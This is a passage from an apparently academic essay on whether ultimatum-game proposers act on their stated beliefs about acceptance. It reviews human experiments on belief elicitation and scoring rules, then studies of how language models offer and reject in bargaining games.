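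The corrections made less difference than these problems suggest. In 2005, Bellemare and colleagues also fitted a model that used the probabilities exactly as proposers stated them, and its estimates of preferences were similar to those from the full model. When the model assumed that everyone knew the actual acceptance rates, the random mistakes needed to explain the ultimatum offers had a scale (λ in the logit rule) of 116 points. Using the uncorrected beliefs instead cut the scale by about half, to 56 points, and using the corrected ones cut it to 46.

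That result applies to the whole sample, and individual forecasts are much less reliable. The 2008 estimates imply that a person's reporting error for a single offer has a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Some of this may not be error, because the model assumes that one person is more optimistic than another by the same amount at every offer. A proposer who honestly thinks that 450 is safe and 300 is hopeless will therefore appear to have misreported. An experimenter needs to know about such differences to tell whether a particular proposer made the best offer. The Dutch study therefore supports using stated beliefs to explain a population's offers, but it doesn't show that one person's answers can reveal that person's motive.

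### Who was being strategic?

To check the model, Bellemare and colleagues estimated preferences from the ultimatum game alone, then used them to predict what dictators would give by setting every acceptance probability to one. The model predicted that 6.9 percent of dictators would give nothing, and 7.3 percent did. It predicted that 75 percent would give 450 or 550 points, and 76 percent did, although it overestimated the share giving 550.

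This success also reduces a concern about risk aversion, which the model leaves out. The model did not predict too much generosity from dictators, who face no risk. It would have done so if proposers had made nearly even offers mainly to avoid risk, because their caution would have shown up in the model as a dislike of being ahead.

A second model assumed that proposers knew the actual acceptance rates. It fitted the whole sample's ultimatum offers about as well as the first, but it did worse for people under 35, predicting that 12 percent of them would offer 150 points when only 1.5 percent did. It predicted dictators' choices badly, with 67.1 percent giving nothing and only 2 percent giving 450 points, the amount that half of them actually gave. The two models fitted the ultimatum offers similarly but implied very different things about what the proposers wanted, which is the problem Manski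 described.

The estimates in *Supplement to "Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population"* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) help explain the failure. In the second model, being 400 points ahead bothers the average proposer as much as losing 874 points, but being 1,000 points ahead bothers them only as much as losing 786. The model therefore implies that when the partner can't refuse, the average proposer would rather keep everything than choose a moderately unequal split. The ultimatum data could hardly correct this oddity. If proposers know that 95 percent of responders will refuse an offer of nothing, not making that offer reveals very little about how they feel about being far ahead. Avoiding low offers is much more informative when proposers think those offers have a reasonable chance of being accepted, as the Dutch proposers did.

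The 67.1 percent figure does not show how much assuming correct forecasts usually distorts results, because it depends on the squared terms, which the second model estimated imprecisely. In the 2005 version, which had no squared terms and included the dictators' choices in its estimates, both assumptions about beliefs led to similar preferences and similar predictions for dictators. Stated beliefs still explained the ultimatum offers better, which agrees with Nyarko and Schotter's (2002) finding that players' stated beliefs predict their choices better than beliefs inferred from past play.

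Bellemare and colleagues then used the first model to simulate offers from four groups of men without jobs, grouped by age and education. In the ultimatum game, most offers in all four groups were nearly even. In the dictator game, the young and highly educated men gave the least, while the older and less educated men remained generous. Beliefs did not vary significantly with age or education, so the difference came from preferences. Bellemare and colleagues concluded that the young and educated men made fair offers for strategic reasons, while the older and less educated men did so because they disliked inequality.

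In the 2005 version, Bellemare and colleagues predicted that a woman under 25 with a university degree and no job would have a 36 percent chance of giving nothing as a dictator but only a 2 percent chance of offering nothing in the ultimatum game. For a woman over 64 who was otherwise the same, the predicted chance of giving nothing as a dictator was about 11 percent. Most bargaining experiments use students, who resemble the younger woman, so they probably make fair offers look more strategic than they are in the wider population.

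A fair ultimatum offer from someone who gives nothing in the dictator game may not be purely strategic, because a mild dislike of inequality can raise the ultimatum offer without producing a dictator gift, as it did for agent B. A proposer with the typical beliefs from the table and no dislike of being ahead is nearly indifferent between offering 450, which is worth 299, and offering 300, which is worth 293. With a β of 0.25, the same offers are worth 285 and 251, so the proposer clearly prefers the fairer one.

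The contrast between young and old also rests on less direct evidence than the overall figures. Only 66 of the ultimatum proposers were under 35, and the four groups' offers are simulated. The estimates of how much people dislike being ahead come partly from responders. Only 31 percent of responders over 54 would accept all 1,000 points, compared with 87 percent of those under 35. The model assumes that age changes this dislike by the same proportion in both roles. That is plausible, but older responders might also refuse the whole sum because it seems suspicious or embarrassing, which wouldn't affect their offers as proposers.

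### When offers change but stated beliefs do not

The Dutch proposers played only once, so the experiment couldn't show whether their beliefs would change after a rejection. *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game* (2015) followed 34 proposers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel through five rounds. In each round they offered part of 50 shekels (about $14) to a new, randomly chosen responder, then stated the smallest amount they thought the responder would accept. They were paid for one randomly chosen round and earned nothing for accurate beliefs.

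The researchers expected a rejection to raise the stated minimum, and the higher minimum to raise the next offer. The stated minimum didn't rise at all, although offers did. The next offer was higher after a rejection than after an acceptance by about 6 percent of the sum, and a second estimate, based on changes in offers, was almost 15 percent. Regression to the mean may inflate the second estimate, since responders only rejected offers of 40 percent or less, and someone who has just made an unusually low offer will probably make a more ordinary one next time.

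One explanation the study suggests is that a rejection changes how much proposers think responders differ, without changing what they expect from the average responder. If a proposer thinks every responder will accept 30 percent of the sum but nothing less, the best offer is 30 percent. Suppose that after a rejection, the proposer thinks a third of responders would accept 20 percent, a third need 30 and a third need 40. The average minimum is still 30 percent, but the best offer is now 40, because everyone accepts it and the proposer keeps 60 percent, while offering 30 earns only about 47 percent on average. If the three minimums were 10, 30 and 50 percent, the best offer would be an even split.

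The same point applies to the 36 of 170 offers that were below the minimum the proposer had just stated. Of the 34 proposers, 15 made at least one such offer. These offers don't necessarily contradict the stated minimums. Suppose half of responders would accept 10 percent and the other half would accept no less than 60. The average minimum is then 35 percent, but the best offer is still 10 percent, which earns the proposer 45 percent on average, while offering 60 earns 40. Some of the 36 offers may well have been mistakes, but we can't tell which ones from a single stated minimum.

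A proposer might also raise an offer after a rejection because the last one failed, without making any new forecast. Researchers could distinguish this from the first explanation by asking proposers for their whole set of acceptance probabilities after each round. In the first example above, the probability for an offer of 30 percent should fall from 100 percent to 67 percent after the rejection. If the stated probabilities stay the same and the offer still rises, the proposer isn't acting on them.

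A proposer who has learned by trial and error that low offers fail may settle on even splits for purely selfish reasons, yet still state probabilities that make a lower offer look better. This makes a large forgone payoff hard to interpret, because the test would count fairness learned from rejection as evidence against pure payoff-seeking. The same could happen with an AI agent whose training rewarded it for offers that partners accepted.

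## Do people act on the beliefs they state?

The ultimatum test assumes that people based their offers on the probabilities they state. Economists have checked this assumption mainly in matrix games, where two players choose at the same time and a table shows the payoffs for each combination of actions. They compare each player's choice with the best response to that player's forecast of the partner's action.

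### Three experiments

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had 28 students play one game 60 times, always with the same partner. Each player chose Green or Red, and the pair split eight points. The first player got six points if both chose Green, five if both chose Red and three if they differed, and the second player got the rest. Before every choice, players wrote down the probability that their partner would choose each colour and could earn up to 10 cents for accuracy.

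If the first player thinks the partner will choose Green with probability *p*, Green is worth 3 + 3*p* and Red is worth 5 − 2*p*, so Green is better whenever *p* is above .4. The students chose the best response to their stated beliefs in 1,272 of 1,680 decisions, or about three quarters. Best responses to forecasts calculated from the partner's past moves matched only about 55 percent of choices. The test of stated beliefs is lenient, because a player who believed .95 but stated .45 would still look consistent. A proposer's best offer depends on several probabilities, so errors in the stated numbers matter more.

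In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had participants play 14 games once each, with three actions per player and no results shown until the end. Participants failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Random mistakes could explain some of these failures, so Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker estimated one set of beliefs from the actions and another from the stated beliefs, allowing for mistakes in both. Schotter and Trevino (2013) report in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* that the two sets differed significantly in most games.

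The forecasts showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions. People seemed to pay more attention to the partner's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they played. Similarly, a proposer might offer half out of habit, then think about the responder for the first time when the experimenter asks for a forecast, and decide that most people would accept $30. That forecast would be sincere, but it could not have guided the offer, and researchers using the test would wrongly attribute the offer to a concern for fairness.

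Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found more consistency in a similar design. In ten games with three actions each, also played once, 67.2 percent of choices were best responses to stated beliefs.

### What chance would give, and why the rates differ

Someone who chooses at random will best-respond to their stated beliefs half the time with two actions, a third of the time with three and a quarter of the time with four. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists best-response rates from 52 to 89 percent in earlier experiments and adds a new experiment with four actions. The 89 percent comes from Manski and Neri (2013), whose players hid $10 in one of two boxes or guessed where it was.

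To compare these rates, suppose people act on their stated belief in some share of decisions and choose at random in the rest. If the best-response rate is *b* and the chance rate is *c*, that share is (*b* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

| Experiment | Actions | Best responses | By chance | Implied share acting on stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% | 78% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 76% | 50% | 51% |
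| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |

Nyarko and Schotter's rate is nine points higher than Rey-Biel's, but the difference disappears after this adjustment. The adjustment is rough, because people who ignore their beliefs rarely choose at random. In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, an earlier version of Rey-Biel's study, each player had, in half of the games, an action that was worse than another no matter what the partner did. Someone who avoided those actions and otherwise picked at random would best-respond at least 42 percent of the time. The actual rate averaged 73 percent, but fell to 55 and 47.5 percent in the two games that players could not solve by ruling out bad actions step by step.

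The gap between Rey-Biel's results and those of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker is harder to explain, since both studies used one-shot games with three actions. The earlier version of Rey-Biel's study suggests several reasons. The experiment used small payoffs stated directly in pounds, which made expected values easier to calculate. It asked how many of ten opponents would choose each action, which people may find easier than giving a probability for one opponent. Its games were also constant-sum, meaning a player could help the partner only by giving up an equal amount. Anyone who cares more about their own payoff than the partner's should therefore still maximise their own.

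The constant-sum design probably explains only a small part of the gap. The published study used both kinds of game, and Schotter and Trevino report best-response rates of 69.4 percent in constant-sum games and 64.9 percent in the others. Even the lower figure is 13 percentage points above Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's. The two experiments also differed in other procedures, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered most.

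The constant-sum results are the more useful benchmark for the ultimatum test because fairness gives players little reason to depart from their best response in these games. People still failed to choose it in about a quarter of the decisions in Nyarko and Schotter's experiment and almost a third of those in Rey-Biel's. A single offer that isn't the best response to the proposer's forecasts is therefore weak evidence that fairness motivated it.

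### Beliefs that change from one moment to the next

Some of these misses may occur because people don't have a single probability in mind. Wolff and Folli describe a model in which a person holds a range of possible probabilities and draws one from it each time they make a decision or report a belief, so the probability they act on can differ from the one they report.

Suppose a proposer with $100 is certain that a responder would accept $50, but can't decide whether the chance of the responder accepting $40 is .75 or .90. Offering $50 leaves the proposer $50, while offering $40 has an expected payoff of $45 if the chance is .75 and $54 if it is .90. The proposer might think of .75 when choosing, offer $50, then state .90 when the experimenter asks. The proposer would then appear to have given up $4 in expected payoff, despite wanting only money and answering honestly. It is equally likely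 that a proposer will think of .90 when choosing and .75 when answering, and so appear to have offered too little. If the figure that comes to mind when answering is independent of the one that came to mind when choosing, half of such proposers will look inconsistent.

Wolff and Folli first tried to reduce uncertainty by giving people information. Their 55 participants each faced 24 tasks in which they chose one of four labelled boxes and won €7 if a randomly selected earlier participant had chosen a different one. Before choosing, they saw between zero and 360 earlier choices. The best-response rate stayed at about 68 percent however many they saw. Wolff and Folli argue that the information had no net effect because it made people more certain when it agreed with what they already thought and less certain when it contradicted it.

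Wolff and Folli adopted that explanation after seeing the result, so the main experiment is not an independent test of it. They then ran two more experiments to test the model's predictions. In one, they asked people for the same forecast again seven seconds later, with no new information, and people often gave different probabilities. The model also predicted when people's answers would change. Uncertainty still predicted inconsistency after Wolff and Folli allowed for the cost of each mistake, so the inconsistent choices were not just cases where the choice hardly mattered.

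Other evidence on confidence is mixed. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksman (2013) in which people who gave one action a probability above 85 percent best-responded 70 to 85 percent of the time, more often than people with less decisive beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people with more decisive beliefs best-responded less often.

### Asking first can change the choice

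Asking people for forecasts before they choose may make them think about their partner when they otherwise wouldn't. Croson (2000) tested this in a public goods game, where four players decide how much to put into a fund that benefits the whole group but costs the contributor. According to Schotter and Trevino, players who had to forecast the others' contributions gave significantly less than players who didn't, although the difference disappeared by the end of the experiment. If proposers react the same way, asking first would make their offers more strategic than usual.

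Later public goods experiments had mixed results. Gächter and Renner (2010) found that paying for forecasts raised contributions, but Wilcox and Feltovich (2000) found no significant effect. Schotter and Trevino suggest that asking for beliefs mostly speeds up learning that would have happened anyway. This explanation fits Croson's result but not Gächter and Renner's, where the effect grew over ten rounds.

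The evidence from matrix games is more reassuring, though not conclusive. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking for beliefs first had mostly insignificant effects. The earlier version of Rey-Biel's study found no effect on choices either, but it compared small groups and could have missed a moderate one. Nyarko and Schotter ran their game again without asking for beliefs and concluded that people played in much the same way. But they tested for a difference with two models of how players learn, and one gave a p-value of 0.0145, which is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

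Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, studied a repeated game where one player could win 19 points from one outcome but only one point from another. Paying for forecasts changed how that player behaved in the early rounds, but an unpaid question about what the partner would do next did not. Their results also limit what we can conclude from Nyarko and Schotter, because beliefs inferred from the partner's past moves sometimes predicted players' actions better than their stated beliefs did.

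### Paying for accurate forecasts

The usual way to pay people for stating their beliefs is the quadratic scoring rule, which reduces their payment in proportion to the square of their error. Suppose an experimenter offers up to $10 for a forecast of whether a responder will accept $30. If the proposer states probability *q*, the payment is 10 × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] dollars if the responder accepts and 10 × (1 − *q*²) dollars if not. The table shows what a proposer who really believes the probability is .80 can expect to earn.

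| Stated probability | Payment if accepted | Payment if rejected | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| .70 | $9.10 | $5.10 | $8.30 |
| .80 | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| .90 | $9.90 | $1.90 | $8.30 |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |

Stating the true belief earns the most on average, but only slightly more than stating a number close to it. The average loss from a false report is $10 times the square of the error, so misstating the probability by ten percentage points costs 10 cents. People who find it hard to settle on a number therefore have little reason to try harder.

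Risk-averse proposers have a reason to state a different probability from the one they believe, because a report closer to .50 narrows the gap between what they are paid if the responder accepts and what they are paid if the responder rejects. If a proposer values a payment *y* at *y*^(1−*r*), with an *r* of 0.5, and believes the chance of acceptance is .80, the best report is about .74. Compared with stating .80, this report pays 28 cents less if the responder accepts and 92 cents more if the responder rejects.

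Errors of this size can change the result of the ultimatum test. Agent A, whose forgone payoff was $2, expected a .85 chance of acceptance for $40 and .98 for $50. A person with the same beliefs and an *r* of 0.5 would state about .78 and .94 under the quadratic rule. Those reports give expected payoffs of $46.80 for offering $40 and $47 for offering $50, so the even split would appear to maximise expected payoff.

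The binarised scoring rule avoids this problem in theory by rewarding accuracy with a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. In Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), the experimenter draws a random number between zero and one and awards the prize if the report's squared error is smaller than that number. A proposer who states .80 has a 96 percent chance of the prize if the responder accepts and a 36 percent chance if not. If the proposer believes .80, the overall chance is 84 percent, and any other report lowers it. Since only two payments are possible, risk aversion no longer matters, and anyone who prefers the larger payment should tell the truth. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic one.

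The theory requires people to understand, or at least trust, that honest reports give them the best chance of winning the prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining the binarised rule's incentives made people less truthful. When they let people choose directly among the sets of prize chances that the rule offers, most did not pick the one that is best in theory. False reports leaned towards the centre, as they would under the quadratic rule if people were risk-averse. In their 2020 working paper, more than 40 percent of reports were false when people had clear information about the incentives, and only 15 percent of participants were consistently truthful. People told the truth most often when the experimenters gave them no numerical information about the incentives.

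Paying for forecasts is therefore not clearly better than simply asking for them. In Trautmann and van de Kuilen's comparison, the paid methods were better than a plain question only at predicting the forecasters' own behaviour. The plain question did equally well on accuracy and on additivity, which requires the probabilities of an event happening and not happening to add up to one. Correcting for risk aversion made the scoring-rule reports more additive. The ultimatum test needs the belief that guided the proposer's choice, even if it was wrong, so the paid methods' advantage in predicting behaviour matters more than the ties on accuracy and additivity. But paid forecasts could also match choices more closely because people adjusted one to fit the other.

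A more recent online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, gives less support to paying participants. According to its summary, a plain question may be at least as accurate as the paid methods, at lower cost, and the binarised rule performed poorly even among people who were good with numbers.

Paying people for accurate forecasts also lets them hedge, that is, use the forecast to insure against a bad result in the game. Suppose two players each win a prize if they both choose A or both choose B, and one of them can win an equal prize by correctly predicting the other's choice. By choosing A and predicting B, that player is certain to win one prize, whatever they expect. Blanco and colleagues (2010), whose experiments Schotter and Trevino describe, found that 32.5 percent of people hedged in a game like this when both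 the game and the forecast paid. Only about 15 to 17 percent made the same combination of choices when just one of the two paid. In a prisoners' dilemma, where the chance to hedge was less obvious, Blanco and colleagues found no significant effect.

In the ultimatum game, a risk-averse proposer could hedge by understating the chance that the responder will accept their offer, because the forecast would then pay more if the offer were rejected. This would make the offer look worse than the proposer thought it was and inflate the forgone payoff. Experimenters can prevent this by choosing at random whether to pay for the offer or a forecast. They can also reduce the temptation by making the forecast worth much less than the game. In the earlier version of Rey-Biel's study, players could earn up to £11 from a game but only £2 from their forecasts.

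### Beliefs that follow from the choice

A match between an offer and a forecast does not prove that the forecast led to the offer. Bauer and Wolff (2018) discuss several other possible explanations. People may assume that others think as they do (the consensus effect), expect whatever would suit them (wishful thinking), or state beliefs that make a past choice look sensible (ex-post rationalisation).

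The consensus effect is a particular problem in the ultimatum game. A proposer who would angrily refuse a $20 offer may assume that most responders would too. Their sense of fairness then leads them both to offer an even split and to predict that responders will reject low offers, which makes the even split look strategic. Wishful thinking biases predictions the other way when someone makes a low offer and persuades themselves that the responder will accept it.

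Rationalisation can also make a fair offer look strategic. A person who feels foolish about giving money away might lower their forecasts for smaller offers without intending to deceive anyone.

Nyarko and Schotter considered whether players chose by some private rule and then stated beliefs to justify the choice. This could explain why players' stated beliefs earned less under the scoring rule ($4.26) than a simple average of the partner's past moves would have ($4.43). Nyarko and Schotter argued that if players were secretly responding to that average, their choices should have been best responses to it as well as to their stated beliefs. Often the choices were best responses only to the stated beliefs. This rules out one private rule but leaves many others, such as choosing whichever colour won last time or preferring equal outcomes.

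The low rates of consistency are better evidence against widespread rationalisation. If people routinely invented beliefs to fit their choices, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's participants would not have contradicted themselves in almost half of the games. In Wolff and Folli's list, the best-response rate for that study is 52 percent overall and 59 percent when people stated beliefs before acting. Rationalisation should produce the opposite pattern, because it should be easier when the choice comes first. This evidence does not rule out rationalisation in the ultimatum game, where people may care more about justifying themselves than they do in an abstract game about rows and columns.

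Bellemare and colleagues modelled beliefs and preferences jointly, allowing the two to be correlated. This helps with the consensus effect, which links a person's beliefs to their lasting preferences. It helps less with rationalisation, because the model treats the remaining errors in people's forecasts as random, whereas someone who adjusts a forecast to fit the offer they have just made introduces an error that depends on that offer.

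Another approach is to ask observers, who have no choices of their own to justify. Palfrey and Wang (2009), in an experiment that Schotter and Trevino summarise, showed observers the first five rounds played by pairs from Nyarko and Schotter's study, then asked them to forecast the next five rounds one at a time. Observers paid by the quadratic rule or another rule that rewards truthful forecasts were more accurate than the players had been. The observers also had no game payoff to hedge and more attention to spare, so their greater accuracy doesn't show whether self-justification, hedging or limited attention had distorted the players' forecasts. Under the quadratic rule, the observers' forecasts were significantly correlated with the players' own, which suggests that the players' stated beliefs reflected what had happened in the game and were not simply excuses for their choices.

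However, an observer's forecast can't replace the proposer's own in the ultimatum test. The observer may predict responders' behavior better, but a proposer who wrongly expects lower offers to be rejected still has a strategic reason to offer half. Using the observer's forecast would make that offer look generous.

### What carries over to language models

Yamin and colleagues collect decisions and beliefs in separate contexts. Doing the same with a language model's offers and forecasts prevents order effects and keeps the model from giving a forecast just to justify an offer it has already made.

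Asking for the offer and the prediction in separate contexts does not remove the consensus effect, because the same training shapes both. A model that has learned to treat low offers as insulting may offer half in one context and predict in another that people will refuse $20. The experimenter can look for this by having the model play the responder and comparing the offers it refuses with those it expects others to refuse. A match would suggest a consensus effect but not prove it, since the model may also be right about people.

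The payment methods used with people do not work for AI models. A scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster receives the money and wants more of it, and a promise of $10 in a prompt is only text. The promise may still change the numbers the model states, as other changes in wording can, but the proof that truthful reporting pays best no longer applies. Explaining the formula could also distort the answers. A plain question avoids that risk, but researchers still have to test whether the answers guide the model's choices by comparing them with its decisions.

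## What do language models offer, expect and reject in ultimatum games?

No published study appears to have asked a language model proposer how likely its partner is to accept each offer and then scored the model's own offer against its answers. Researchers have recorded many models' offers and some models' refusals, but not proposers' forecasts of which offers their partners would refuse.

### Offers without forecasts

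Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In ultimatum games where players split 100 tokens, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent and OpenAI's newest models offered less. The games lasted ten rounds and players saw the full history, so a proposer could raise its offer after a refusal without predicting the partner's response.

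Affonso's other games hint at the models' motives. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, nobody can punish a player for what it does in the last round. Across games of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54 percent in round nine to zero in round ten. Gemini's cooperation therefore looks strategic, while Claude's looks more like something it values, though Affonso adds that Claude may not have reasoned backwards from the end.

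The dictator game removes the threat of punishment more directly, because the partner cannot refuse the offer. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4 percent on average in this game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) measured an average ultimatum game offer of 47 percent from a Llama model of the same version and size. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but the partner's right to refuse seems to add only about one percentage point to this model's offers. The human averages that Bin Tareaf uses for comparison differ by 12 points, at 40 percent in the ultimatum game and 28 percent in the dictator game. Fear of rejection therefore probably doesn't explain the model's nearly even splits. A habit of answering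 "half" would produce similar numbers in both games.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. They measured how this activity differed between prompts to be generous and prompts to be selfish, then added the difference while the model played other games. Pushing the model towards generosity raised both its ultimatum offers and the smallest offer it would accept as a responder, so the higher offers have two possible explanations. A proposer that gives more weight to equality will offer more, but so will a selfish one that expects its partner to have the same higher minimum. Asking the model how likely its partner is to accept each offer, before and after the change, would help to separate these explanations.

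Offers vary so much between language models that results from one are a poor guide to another. Bin Tareaf's benchmark covers 12 models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Their average offers ranged from 20 to 60 percent, and seven averaged between 47 and 51 percent. Only Qwen2.5-14B averaged within five points of the human average of 40 percent.

Some models offer more than half. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) varied the stakes and told models that their opponent was a human or an AI. Some proposers kept as much as they could, others made offers like those of people, and a third group gave most of the money away. The Becker Friedman Institute's brief on the research, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026), calls the first pattern "Spock mode". Araujo and Uhlig labelled the third "altruistic", but their revised abstract adds that these offers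 "actually reflect acceptance risk".

Forecasts of how likely a partner is to accept each offer would quantify this distinction between intrinsic and strategic fairness. A proposer who offers $60 out of $100 keeps at most $40. This offer earns more on average than an even split only if the chance of the partner accepting $50 is less than 80 percent of the chance of it accepting $60. A money-maximising proposer would therefore have to expect a partner to refuse an even split at least one time in five. Mentioning the risk of rejection in its reasoning does not show that a model thinks the risk is that high.

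### When "beliefs" are instructions

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 games between agents built on six language models, with $10 at stake. They gave each agent a "prosocial belief", which was greedy, fair or selfless. "Belief" is misleading here, because they use it interchangeably with "personality", and it sets the agent's own preferences rather than its expectations about what its partner will accept. They expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70 percent, a fair one to keep half and a selfless one to keep no more than 30 percent.

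Some of Yadav and colleagues' prompts came closer to asking for a forecast by telling the agent to reason about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting. But the agent replied in words, without giving a probability for each offer, just before making its own offer. The researchers report that these prompts brought agents closer to the shares the researchers expected of people than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. Most of the differences between reasoning methods did not hold in a second analysis that allowed for related games having related results.

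In October 2026, Yadav and colleagues also corrected their comparison of agents that followed their assigned disposition with agents that departed from it. The original comparison had included some combinations that never occurred in the games. In the corrected analysis, agents usually came closer to the expected shares when they followed their disposition, but greedy and selfless agents still ended up with less extreme splits than expected.

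The games also lasted up to five rounds, and both players got nothing only if they had not agreed by the end. This changes the best first offer. If the earlier proposer with $10 is certain that $5 would be accepted and gives $3 a 60 percent chance, offering $5 is better when there is only one round. With two rounds, the proposer can try $3 and offer $5 if the responder refuses, which earns $6.20 on average. A low opening offer in such a game may be a low-risk test of what the responder will accept, and an experimenter who scored it as a final offer would misjudge it.

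*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) comes closer to belief elicitation, but it uses the trust game. In this game, one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to return. The researchers described several types of partner, asked agents how much they would send to each, and compared the answers with what the agents later did. The answers are therefore agents' predictions of their own behaviour, while the ultimatum test requires their predictions of the partner's behaviour.

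### Measuring fairness without measuring beliefs

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used the standard Fehr–Schmidt formula to estimate inequity aversion for Google's Gemma-7B from games over 2 to 10 units of money, each repeated 100 times. They calculated β, the dislike of being ahead, from the model's average offer, and α, the dislike of being behind, from the lowest offer it usually accepted. They report a β of about 0.54 and an α of about 0.45, and conclude that Gemma, unlike people, is more averse to being ahead than to being behind.

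The formula is printed correctly, but an average offer does not determine β, and the article gives no equation for getting from one to the other. The smallest β that would make a proposer offer half depends on what the proposer expects:

| Proposer's forecast | Smallest β that leads to an even split |
|---|---|
| The partner accepts everything | 0.50 |
| Agent B's probabilities | 0.39 |
| Agent A's probabilities | 0.12 |
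| The chance of acceptance equals the share offered | 0 |

All four proposers can make the same offer. An experimenter who assumes that the risk of rejection doesn't affect their offers will conclude that each has a β of at least 0.5, even though the last may not care about fairness at all. The more a proposer expects low offers to be rejected, the more this method can exaggerate its dislike of being ahead.

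Gemma's estimated β depends heavily on the missing forecasts. Corazzini and colleagues found that Gemma accepted any positive offer as a responder. If it expected its partner to do the same when it was the proposer, a low positive offer carried no risk of rejection, and its nearly even offers suggest a β of at least 0.5. If it expected the partner to respond like a person, β could be close to zero.

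The estimate of α doesn't require a forecast, but it has a different problem. A responder that gets 1 unit out of 10 is 8 units behind, so under the formula it accepts only if α is at most 1/8, or 0.125. If Gemma accepted offers that small, an α of 0.45 is too high for those games.

### What models refuse when refusing pays

Responders don't need to predict their partner's choice either, so their decisions are easier to interpret. But a model that refuses a low offer may still be imitating human behavior described in its training data. Bin Tareaf tested for this by giving responders 40 points for rejecting a share of 100 points. A responder that maximizes its points should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. A responder that imitates people's tendency to refuse less than about a third will accept 33 or 37 points. Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish the two, because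 both refuse lower offers and accept higher ones.

In the original version, each model played both roles, and seven of nine never faced an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave responders fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with 20 games at each offer, under both the ordinary and the changed rules. A model's acceptance function is the share of games in which it accepts each offer. Its threshold is the point where the model switches from mostly refusing to mostly accepting.

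| Effect of paying 40 points for rejection | Models |
|---|---|
| Threshold where the payment requires it | R1-Distill |
| Threshold rose | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Threshold fell | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral (50 to 45) |
| Threshold appeared at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Threshold did not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5, Gemma-2 |
| No threshold under the changed rules | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 |

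R1-Distill, the only model in the group with reasoning training, refused offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Its choices agreed with the payoffs 98 percent of the time, compared with a median of 61 percent for all the models. A model that refused every offer would score above that median, because refusing is right for six of the nine offers, or 67 percent. The offer at which a model switches from refusing to accepting is therefore more informative than its score.

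Bin Tareaf acknowledges that one small reasoning model can't establish that reasoning training causes this. The count of one success in 12 may also be slightly too low. Bin Tareaf puts Qwen2.5-7B among the models that fell short, but a responder loses nothing by setting a threshold of 40, because it gets the same payoff whether it accepts or rejects 40 points.

Bin Tareaf calls Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a remembered threshold. The model had no threshold in the ordinary game, but when a rejection earned it 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Memory is a plausible explanation, but a mild aversion to being ahead would also fit. Suppose a rejection still leaves the proposer with nothing. A responder that subtracts 0.2 points for each point it is ahead (β = 0.2) then values the 40 points at only 32. If it subtracts nothing for being behind, it will refuse 30 and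 accept 33, and it will accept every offer in the ordinary game. The variant therefore clearly separates memory from calculation only for a responder that values nothing but its own points.

### Checking forecasts about a copy

An acceptance function can also be used to check a model's forecasts. The experimenter first measures how often the model accepts each offer. In new conversations, the experimenter tells the same model that its partner is a copy of itself, with the same instructions and settings, and asks how likely the copy is to accept each offer. The forecast's error is the difference between the stated probability and the measured rate. The experimenter must tell the responder in the first step that it faces a copy, since knowing this could change what it accepts.

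Qwen3-8B accepted every offer on the schedule, so against a copy of itself it could offer 10 points and keep 90. Its average offer was 22, leaving it 78. If it correctly forecasts that a copy would accept 10, fear of rejection can't explain the 12 points it gives up. But suppose it believes an offer of 10 has a 60 percent chance of acceptance and an offer of 20 has a 95 percent chance. The expected payoffs are then 54 and 76 points, so offering about 20 would be a sensible response to a mistaken belief. The acceptance function can be used to check whether the forecasts are accurate, but the forgone payoff still has to be calculated from the forecasts.

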